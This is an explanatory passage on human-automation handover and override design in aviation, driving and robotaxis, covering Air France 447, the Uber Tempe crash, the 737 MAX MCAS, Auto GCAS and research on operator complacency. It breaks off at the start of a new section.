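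A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that takeover alerts shortened takeover time by about 65% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, by about 15%. Heavier traffic also shortened it, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that drivers took about half a second longer with traffic around them. A car braking ahead can shorten takeover time by making the need to act more urgent, and a car alongside can lengthen it by making it harder to choose what to do, so an average over both situations is of little use to a designer.

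Car drivers learn what satisfies a monitoring system, just as train drivers do with vigilance devices. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The drivers received nearly 4,000 attention warnings and usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which silenced the warning whether or not they had looked at the traffic. Over the weeks, they got quicker at stopping warnings from escalating. An eye-tracking camera is harder to satisfy by reflex, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

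### Air France 447: an abrupt return of control

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust disconnected within seconds. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that one of the two co-pilots announced "I have the controls" almost at once.

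That was an excellent response by the usual measure of takeover time. But the co-pilot then pulled the nose up and kept pulling. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

The aircraft was flying normally when the crew had to take over. Keeping roughly the same attitude and engine power would have kept it safe while the ice cleared, and the false speed readings lasted less than a minute, but the pilots did not know this. A chime and a light signalled that the autopilot was off, and other messages described the consequences, but none showed that the speed readings disagreed. The crew had to work out the cause at night, in turbulence, with the captain on a rest break. They had practised flying with unreliable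 airspeed near the ground but had not been trained to do so by hand at cruising height, where the controls respond differently.

The failure also switched the control software to a backup mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall, so the same pull on the stick was more dangerous than it would have been a minute earlier. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data from the angle sensors. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

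The principle of warning early is hard to apply to Air France 447, because the pitot tubes iced up with little notice and the autopilot could not stop the aircraft and wait. The crew had more than enough time to reach for the controls, but too little help understanding the situation they had taken over. The designers could have improved the content of the call by naming the failed measurement and displaying the attitude and power to hold.

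### Tempe: a call that came too late to use

Late on the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 43 miles an hour, with a safety operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

The operator was supposed to be watching throughout, so the car had no driver to call back in the sense of Regulation 157. According to the NTSB, which investigated, the operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A phone was streaming a television programme. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer a few hundredths of a second before it.

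The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and was relying on the operator to act in the meantime. But the system did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about four metres away.

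An earlier call might have given the operator just enough room to stop. At 43 miles an hour (19.2 metres a second), the car was about 108 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. An average takeover of 2.7 seconds would have used 52 metres, and holding a phone might have added another 26. That would have left 30 metres, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 26. This margin of only 4 metres assumes that a warning at first detection was practical. It may not have been, because an operator would soon have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded for every unidentified object beside a road.

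Automatic emergency braking was a better remedy. The Volvo that Uber modified came with such a system, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. Months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. After the crash, Uber restored the second person, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on.

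### Supervising several machines at once

One operator per machine is expensive, so companies want each operator to look after several. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a simple measure of how many, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a delivery robot runs alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others before the first needs attention again. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can handle, is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

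Five is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots take turns. Real robots need help at irregular moments, so some have to wait. A standard queueing model gives the average wait if both the calls and the length of each job vary at random around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds:

| Robots | Average wait for the operator | Share of time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 seconds | 38% |
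| 3 | 7 seconds | 55% |
| 4 | 12 seconds | 69% |
| 5 | 19 seconds | 80% |

With five robots, one is idle in the queue on average, even though the operator is free a fifth of the time. Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT therefore added waiting time to the bottom of the fraction. For four robots, the formula then gives 60 ÷ (15 + 12) + 1 = 3.2, so by this standard the operator cannot keep up with all four. For three robots it gives 3.7, so three is the practical limit.

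Part of the wait is the time an operator who has just switched robots needs to work out where the new one is and what it was doing. This is the understanding step of a takeover, repeated many times an hour. If it takes five seconds per call, the result of the original formula drops from 5 to 4, even without a queue.

Simultaneous calls are worse still. If a network fault stops all five robots at once, the last one waits a minute. This delay can't be predicted from averages, because the robots may have called at well-spaced times for months.

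AI agents that ask for help create the same queue. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent at tier T3 handles a whole task but passes it to a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Their example is an agent that reviews alerts about suspicious share trading, closes the minor ones with a written reason and escalates any that show an unknown pattern. They write that "the handoff is where the risk resides". Such an agent can usually pause safely, but if market turmoil produces hundreds of unknown patterns in one morning, the analysts will have to hurry or let the cases pile up.

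### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis have no human driver, so the person they call for help is in an office. Waymo, the largest American operator, mostly uses this person as an adviser. When a car meets something confusing, such as cones that could mean either a closed lane or a partly open one, it sends camera views and a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a route. The car's software then decides what to do, and it steers and brakes the car itself, so a short delay in the connection does little harm, as in Ferrell and Sheridan's scheme for machines in space.

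Advice from a remote operator can still do harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the NTSB's early findings, the assistant wrongly answered no, so the car drove past the bus.

Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were in service, the assistants would be fully occupied once each car needed help 2.3% of the time on average. The real limit is higher because many cars are parked or charging at any moment.

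Cruise, a now-closed rival owned by General Motors, published enough figures in 2023 to compare the theory with practice. Its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time, which implies a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per assistant. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The spare capacity was sensible if the company wanted calls answered within seconds.

Waymo faced the problem of simultaneous calls on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Cars that run the same software are likely to get stuck at the same time, so a company needs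 either enough assistants to handle peak demand or cars that can handle these situations without help.

If no operator answers, a robotaxi falls back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, which depends on its software correctly identifying what is happening around the car. In October 2023 another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane is reasonable after most collisions, but in this case staying in place would have been safer.

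In remote driving, unlike remote advice, the person steers and brakes over the network. Vay, a German company, uses remote drivers in Las Vegas to deliver rental cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. If the video and the returning command together take 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres during that delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Because control depends on the connection, the car also needs its own way to stop if the signal drops. A remote driver has to watch a moving car continuously, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one, though the driver can switch to another car as soon as the customer takes over the first.

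## Who prevails when operator and machine disagree

An operator who has taken control may still give a command that the software blocks or opposes. For example, a pilot may pull the nose up to clear a hill while the flight computers hold it down to prevent a stall. The aircraft can follow only one of them, so the designer has to choose a rule in advance. Each rule rests on a different guess about whether the operator or the software is more likely to be wrong.

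| Rule | Example | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always prevails | Pressing the autopilot's disconnect button | The machine is more likely to be wrong, or the operator knows something it cannot detect |
| The operator prevails with extra effort (soft limit) | Banking a Boeing 777 steeply | Most such commands are slips, but someone who keeps pushing against resistance has a reason |
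| The machine prevails within set bounds (hard limit) | Pulling an Airbus up too sharply | Past the limit, the operator is nearly always wrong and the sensors are right |
| The machine acts at the last moment, then returns control | A fighter's automatic pull-up | The operator is right until almost no time is left, and anyone who still has not acted probably cannot |

One aircraft can use several of these rules. An Airbus pilot can disconnect the autopilot at will, but then flies by hand within limits that the computers enforce.

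### Airbus's hard limits

Envelope protection is control software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and load. Airbus (2023) lists several separate protections, including those for overspeed, pitch, bank and load. Engineers measure load in g, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight, which is 1 in level flight. Airliners have a design load of 2.5 g and a 50% safety margin, so the structure should survive about 3.75 g.

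According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350, the computers normally stop the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15, and stop the wings from banking past 67 degrees. They also limit the load, but the FAA requires that the pilot still be able to reach at least 2.5 g, or 2 g with the flaps extended.

The bank and load limits fit together, because a level turn needs extra lift:

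load in a level turn = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)

A gentle airline turn at 25 degrees of bank produces 1.1 g, while a turn at 60 degrees produces 2 g and a turn at 66 degrees almost 2.5 g. The FAA requires that the A350's pilots be able to bank to 66 degrees with the flaps up and 60 with them down, so that the bank limit does not prevent manoeuvres the structure can withstand.

The aircraft holds whatever bank the pilot sets, up to 33 degrees. Between 33 degrees and the hard limit, the pilot has to keep holding the stick to one side to maintain the bank, which decreases when the pilot lets go.

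### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, starting with the 777, warn and resist the pilot without blocking the command. The 777's bank protection starts at about 35 to 40 degrees, according to FullWings (2016), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe. The control wheel then pushes back towards level, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further. There is no fixed stop at 2.5 g either. According to Airways, the pilot can override the resistance in an emergency and take the aircraft beyond its design limits. A single guarded switch removes the protections and gives the pilot direct control of the surfaces. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes the principle behind this, that the pilot is "the final authority" for operating the aircraft.

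Aviation Today (1999) reported the best argument for each side. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the US pilots' union, argued that overloading an aircraft is better than hitting a mountain, because the overload may damage the aircraft and the collision certainly will. His supporters pointed to the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 after its autopilot had masked an engine failure. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed. Rogers wanted a button on the Airbus stick that would allow 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second.

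John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have got into that dive. As the speed fell, its protections would have disconnected altitude hold and given up height to keep the aircraft flying. Lauber also argued that hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees terrain ahead. He can pull the stick all the way back without thinking about a stall, and the computers find the steepest safe climb, retract the speedbrakes and add full power. A pilot who has to feel for the limit by hand loses more height. The button's extra half g could turn a near-stall into a real one, and nobody had data for training pilots to use the button.

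Aerodynamics supports Lauber at low speed. The most load a wing can produce before it stalls is

maximum load = (speed ÷ stalling speed in level flight)²

An aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed, as on a typical landing approach, stalls at 1.7 g, so removing a 2.5 g limit would gain nothing. The limit starts to matter at about 1.6 times the stalling speed. Rogers's argument therefore applies mainly to fast flight, as in the recovery from a steep dive, where an extra g could save hundreds of feet of altitude.

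Accident records are unlikely to settle the argument. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, so very few flights test either kind of limit. Airbus and Boeing aircraft also differ in many other ways.

### When the protections lose their data

Airbus's hard limits depend on sensor data, so the flight computers remove protections when that data is no longer reliable. When everything is working, the aircraft flies in "normal law", which has all the protections. After certain failures, such as the loss of two of the three air data sources, it drops to "alternate law". The load limit remains, but the pilot can stall the aircraft or bank it too far. After further failures, it drops to "direct law", in which the stick moves the control surfaces without any protection.

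The Air France 447 crew went through the first of these changes when ice blocked their speed sensors. The reasoning behind the design is sound, because a computer without reliable airspeed data should not use airspeed to overrule a pilot. But pilots lose the protection just as they lose instruments and the autopilot. As one remedy, Airbus describes a newer function that estimates airspeed mainly from the aircraft's weight, its load and the angle at which its wings meet the air. With this estimate, the autopilot no longer has to disconnect whenever two air data sources fail.

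The opposite failure occurs when the computers accept wrong data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth with 315 people aboard. One of its three air data units began sending brief false readings, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls far below 50 degrees.

The flight computers filtered out such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one reading jumped away from the others. But the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain was already flying by hand and pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It dropped nearly 700 feet, and dived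 again less steeply about three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

The investigators knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, in which this flaw had changed an aircraft's path. That record supports hard limits, since crews stall or overstress aircraft more often than once in 28 million hours. Airbus rewrote the filter, but other faults can trigger the same protection wrongly. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 stuck at the same wrong value during a climb out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. There was no button to turn the protection off, so they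 finally disabled it by switching off part of the air data system, which forced the aircraft into alternate law.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) did not follow Boeing's usual philosophy. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they produced extra lift at a high angle of attack. This made the control column feel too light as the aircraft neared a stall, when certification rules require the pull to keep getting heavier. MCAS restored the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

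In the original version, the sequence was as follows:

1. The pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, and one angle-of-attack sensor gives a high reading. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS uses only one per flight.
2. MCAS tilts the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
3. The pilot can interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, and use the same switch to move the stabiliser back.
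4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again if the sensor still reads high.

If the pilot reverses only part of each movement, the rest accumulates. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds, and had not adequately considered the effect of repeated activations.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column automatically cut off any electric trim that was pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed this cutoff because it was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the pilot's instinctive override did not stop it. Pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches between their seats, but they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

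Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from the start, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew did not know that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, because Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The previous day, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and reached its destination. The override worked, but to use it pilots had to recognise that a procedure written for a different-looking fault applied to theirs.

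On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa, one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees. The pilots recognised the problem and used the cutout switches little more than half a minute after MCAS first activated. But the nose was still heavy, the engines were at take-off power and the speed was rising past the aircraft's limit. The force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The pilots apparently switched the electric trim motor back on to help, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people aboard died. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while the NTSB thought their report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the speed. The two points are compatible, because the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also took away the pilots' easiest way to undo what it had already done.

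The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 addressed each weak point. The flight computers now compare both sensors, and if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right, which is acceptable here because switching MCAS off is safe. MCAS now activates only once for each real rise in the angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabiliser beyond the point where a pilot can hold the nose up with the control column alone. The FAA also required simulator training.

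In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) use the 737 MAX to support a general rule that automation must defer to people, who must always be able to take full control. The rule works well for MCAS, which did not need to override a pilot pulling back on the control column. Tests of a different system, however, showed that letting people intervene at any time can lead to deaths.

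### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and pilots who got too many early warnings ignored them or switched them off.

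The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, flies the recovery itself. It uses satellite and inertial navigation and a stored terrain map to draw a profile of the highest ground ahead. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and takes over when that path is about to touch the profile.

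The height it needs depends strongly on the dive. Once the wings are level, the aircraft follows an arc and loses roughly

height lost = speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ upward acceleration

A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to curve the path after supporting the aircraft's weight. For an aircraft diving at 200 metres a second, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height half a second before the last chance | Height 1.5 seconds before the last chance |
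|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 16 metres | 33 metres | 68 metres |
| 30 degrees | 137 metres | 187 metres | 287 metres |
| 60 degrees | 510 metres | 597 metres | 770 metres |

The figures leave out the time needed to roll level and build up the pull, so a real system must start the recovery earlier. A fixed height makes a poor trigger because an alarm at 600 metres would suit the 60-degree dive but go off constantly for a pilot flying low on purpose.

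The developers had pilots dive at the ground from many angles and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The system therefore waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, which leaves pilots free to fly as aggressively as their mission requires. Waiting also provides better evidence that the pilot is in trouble, because an alert pilot would have reacted by then (Aviation Today, 2018). Arrows converge on the pilot's display just before the system acts, and it returns control to the pilot after the pull-up.

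The first test aircraft let pilots override the automatic recovery at any moment with the stick. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes the NASA engineer Mark Skoog as saying that this changed because a 0.3-second push in the wrong direction lost hundreds of feet of altitude, more than the system had to spare. The later design ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the recovery but lets the pilot pull harder. The first pilot it saved pulled harder, reaching 7 g and levelling off about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

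The pilot can still cancel the whole recovery with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or a push of 19 pounds. This arrangement lets a deliberate act switch the machine off completely but keeps a confused or half-conscious movement from spoiling a recovery already under way, a distinction that the rule of deferring to people does not make. It also avoids the kind of struggle between pilot and autopilot that destroyed China Airlines 140.

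Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's product page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same totals. The system activated with well under a second left in these cases, so few of the pilots are likely to have recovered unaided, although a manufacturer's count of lives saved usually deserves some suspicion. One of the pilots was a trainee who passed out in a hard turn and regained consciousness during the pull-up.

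Pilots had resisted the idea for years, but Skoog told NASA, in remarks AOPA reprinted, that their opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system's arrival. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will fit it to two types of carrier aircraft.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a similar rule to cars: the system brakes hard if it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, estimated in 2025 that these systems prevented 46% of crashes into the vehicle ahead for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years, and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated that pedestrian braking reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%. The systems also sometimes brake with no obstacle ahead, which can cause a collision from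 behind. In 2024, US regulators widened an investigation to nearly three million Hondas after drivers reported such braking. The net benefit is less certain than the headline figures, because complaints do not give a rate per mile and the crash reductions account for extra collisions from behind only if researchers also count crashes in which the braking car was hit. The US rule issued in 2024 tests for false braking by driving a car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Under United Nations rules, the driver must be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

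### When the machine should have priority

The choice between operator and machine can be written as a comparison of expected harm. Let p be the probability that the operator is wrong when the machine's trigger fires. Giving the machine priority does less harm on average if

p × harm from a wrong operator > (1 − p) × harm from a wrong machine

If a crash is 100 times as harmful as a needless pull-up, the machine should prevail whenever the probability that it is right exceeds about 1%. If a wrong intervention would itself cause a crash, the harms are equal and that probability must exceed 50%. Designers can make the machine's priority easier to defend by making it right more often or by making its mistakes less harmful.

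Independent sensors raise p because a single fault is less likely to set off the trigger. Adding sensors does not help much if the same fault can affect most of them at once, as on the Lufthansa A321, where two stuck sensors outvoted the correct one. The software also needs a safe response when it cannot verify its data. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* ranks "do no harm" above avoiding collisions, so a system that cannot verify the aircraft's attitude switches itself off. The original MCAS did not check its two sensors against each other.

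A narrow trigger also raises p, but it is hard to achieve outside fighter aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5% of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They also ran it on recordings of over 8,000 real flights, totaling about 3,000 hours. It would have taken over needlessly in more than 30% of those flights, mostly near airports.

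Light aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, according to the FAA. At the rate in the recordings, the system would take over needlessly on some 80,000 flights in that many hours. Even if it could prevent every fatal accident, a crash would have to be tens of thousands of times worse than a needless takeover to justify using it. Part of the problem is that a light aircraft climbs weakly, so its system has to act earlier than a fighter's, and a normal approach looks much like an impending crash. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs more tuning, and the software could, for example, treat a descent toward a runway as normal.

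When a machine is wrong, it does less harm if its action is brief. Auto GCAS pulls up once and returns control, whereas MCAS could repeat its command for as long as the sensor stayed wrong. But a command from the Qantas computers injured more than a hundred people even though it lasted only moments. The size of the action also matters, which is why the new MCAS is limited in how far it can move the stabiliser.

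The operator also needs a way to cancel the machine's action in the time available. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, want pilots of light aircraft to be able to disconnect the system immediately, most likely with the existing autopilot button. They would also keep the collision software separate from the autopilot's own limits, so that a faulty command could produce only normal rates of movement. A pilot close to the ground has time for one familiar movement, whereas a user can take their time leaving Claude Code's auto mode when it blocks an AI agent's command, because delaying a command usually does no harm. Cancelling should also leave the pilot with working controls, which the cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 did not do.

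## How operators perform as automation increases

A takeover request or a cancel switch is useful only if the person who receives control can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at the tasks it leaves them. Research since then has supported some of the argument's premises more than others.

### Bainbridge's argument

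The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. Operators get what remains, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. After months of watching, an experienced operator may overcorrect like a novice and set the process swinging around its target.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, and people recall best what they use often.
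4. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing.
5. Watching does not keep the operator ready, because people do it badly. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where little happened for more than about half an hour.
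6. Takeovers usually come when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and has less time to think.

If all this is true, automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do well.

Bainbridge also pointed out that even a practiced operator can't check a computer's decisions one by one, because the computer was installed to weigh more factors and decide faster than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

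Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

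The paper reported no experiment of its own, but researchers have tested each of its premises about watching, awareness and skill.

### Missing the failures of a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automatic system's failures. Forty people flew a simple PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to steer and manage fuel while catching the engine faults that an automatic system missed. The later experiments on temporary manual control used the same tasks.

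For some participants, the system detected the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it alternated. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

The participants and the system can be scored together by applying those average rates to the faults that the system missed:

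| System's reliability | Faults the system caught | Faults the participant caught | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Alternating | 11.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 |

On these figures, the system with alternating reliability did slightly better overall than the one with constant high reliability, although the automation itself missed more than twice as many faults. This does not justify making automation less reliable. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a system if artificial failures were added to keep them alert. In later adaptive automation experiments, ten minutes of manual control had a similar benefit without reducing the system's reliability.

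In a second experiment, participants only had to watch for faults, and they caught nearly all of them whether or not the system's reliability varied. So the misses in the first experiment happened because people with other work to do gave less attention to a system that seemed steady, not because they couldn't watch a screen for half an hour. Bainbridge's fifth premise is therefore too strong for short sessions, although a real supervisor usually has other work too.

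Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling this complacency. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention among them, and should look least often at the one that seldom needs help. Even with a perfect strategy, they will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and find that participants looked less often. This matters to designers because telling people to pay more attention to one display will make them neglect another. An alarm or a lighter workload may help more.

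### Which part of the task the machine does

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the premise about awareness in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The system's role ranged from none to full automation, and in between it gave advice or made recommendations that needed consent. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

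People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the automation failed and had lower situation awareness, particularly in understanding what the information meant. They had seen much the same data as those who had worked with less automation, which suggests that having to make a decision, even with help, makes people interpret what they see. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm, and for years many researchers recommended them as the best compromise.

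Endsley and David Kaber then investigated which part of the task mattered. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with various combinations of human and computer control, and the automation failed several times.

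| What the computer did | Normal operation | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the action | Largest improvement | Slower or poorer recovery after a failure |
| Selected the option | Slight improvement | Lower workload and higher situation awareness |
| Generated options jointly with the person | Worse than either doing it alone | |

The last row suggests that designers should not assume sharing a function between a person and a computer is a safe compromise. A person who adds options to the computer's list has to read it, compare it with their own ideas and resolve the differences, which may take longer than making a list alone.

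A test of weapon release in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also favoured keeping the pilot involved. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon, while under full automation the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation. Their tracking was less accurate when they did the whole job by hand than with either kind of automation.

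### The lumberjack effect

Experiments with 30 participants can easily disagree. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis of what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The idea is that more automation should improve routine performance but lead to worse results when the automation fails.

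The experiments had measured different outcomes, from decision accuracy to the time taken to find a fault, and few reported effect sizes in a comparable form. The researchers therefore used only rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by each outcome, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau (τ). A pair of conditions is concordant if the one with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome, and discordant if it ranks lower. Without ties,

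τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Four conditions make six pairs. If five are concordant and one is discordant, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about .67. A τ of 1 means that the rankings match perfectly, −1 that they are exactly reversed, and 0 that there are as many concordant pairs as discordant ones. The formula must be corrected for ties. For example, if the two less automated of three conditions tie and the other two pairs are concordant, the corrected τ is .82.

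The researchers then averaged τ across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

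Automation clearly helps in routine work. The evidence that it worsens performance after a failure and reduces situation awareness is weaker, because the tests were one-tailed, meaning that they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-values (the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if automation had no effect) to about .06 for performance after a failure and .10 for situation awareness.

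The published p-value for workload appears to be wrong, because the reported t of −1.284 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11. Two of the 12 experiments found that workload rose with automation, and four found no relationship, so designers should not count on automation to make the work feel lighter.

Tau measures how consistent an ordering is, not how large the differences are. An average of −.337 could therefore come from operators who needed two extra seconds after a failure or from operators who lost control completely.

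Even so, the pattern has had some influence outside the laboratory. NASA teaches it to engineers in training slides.

### A boundary between analysing and choosing

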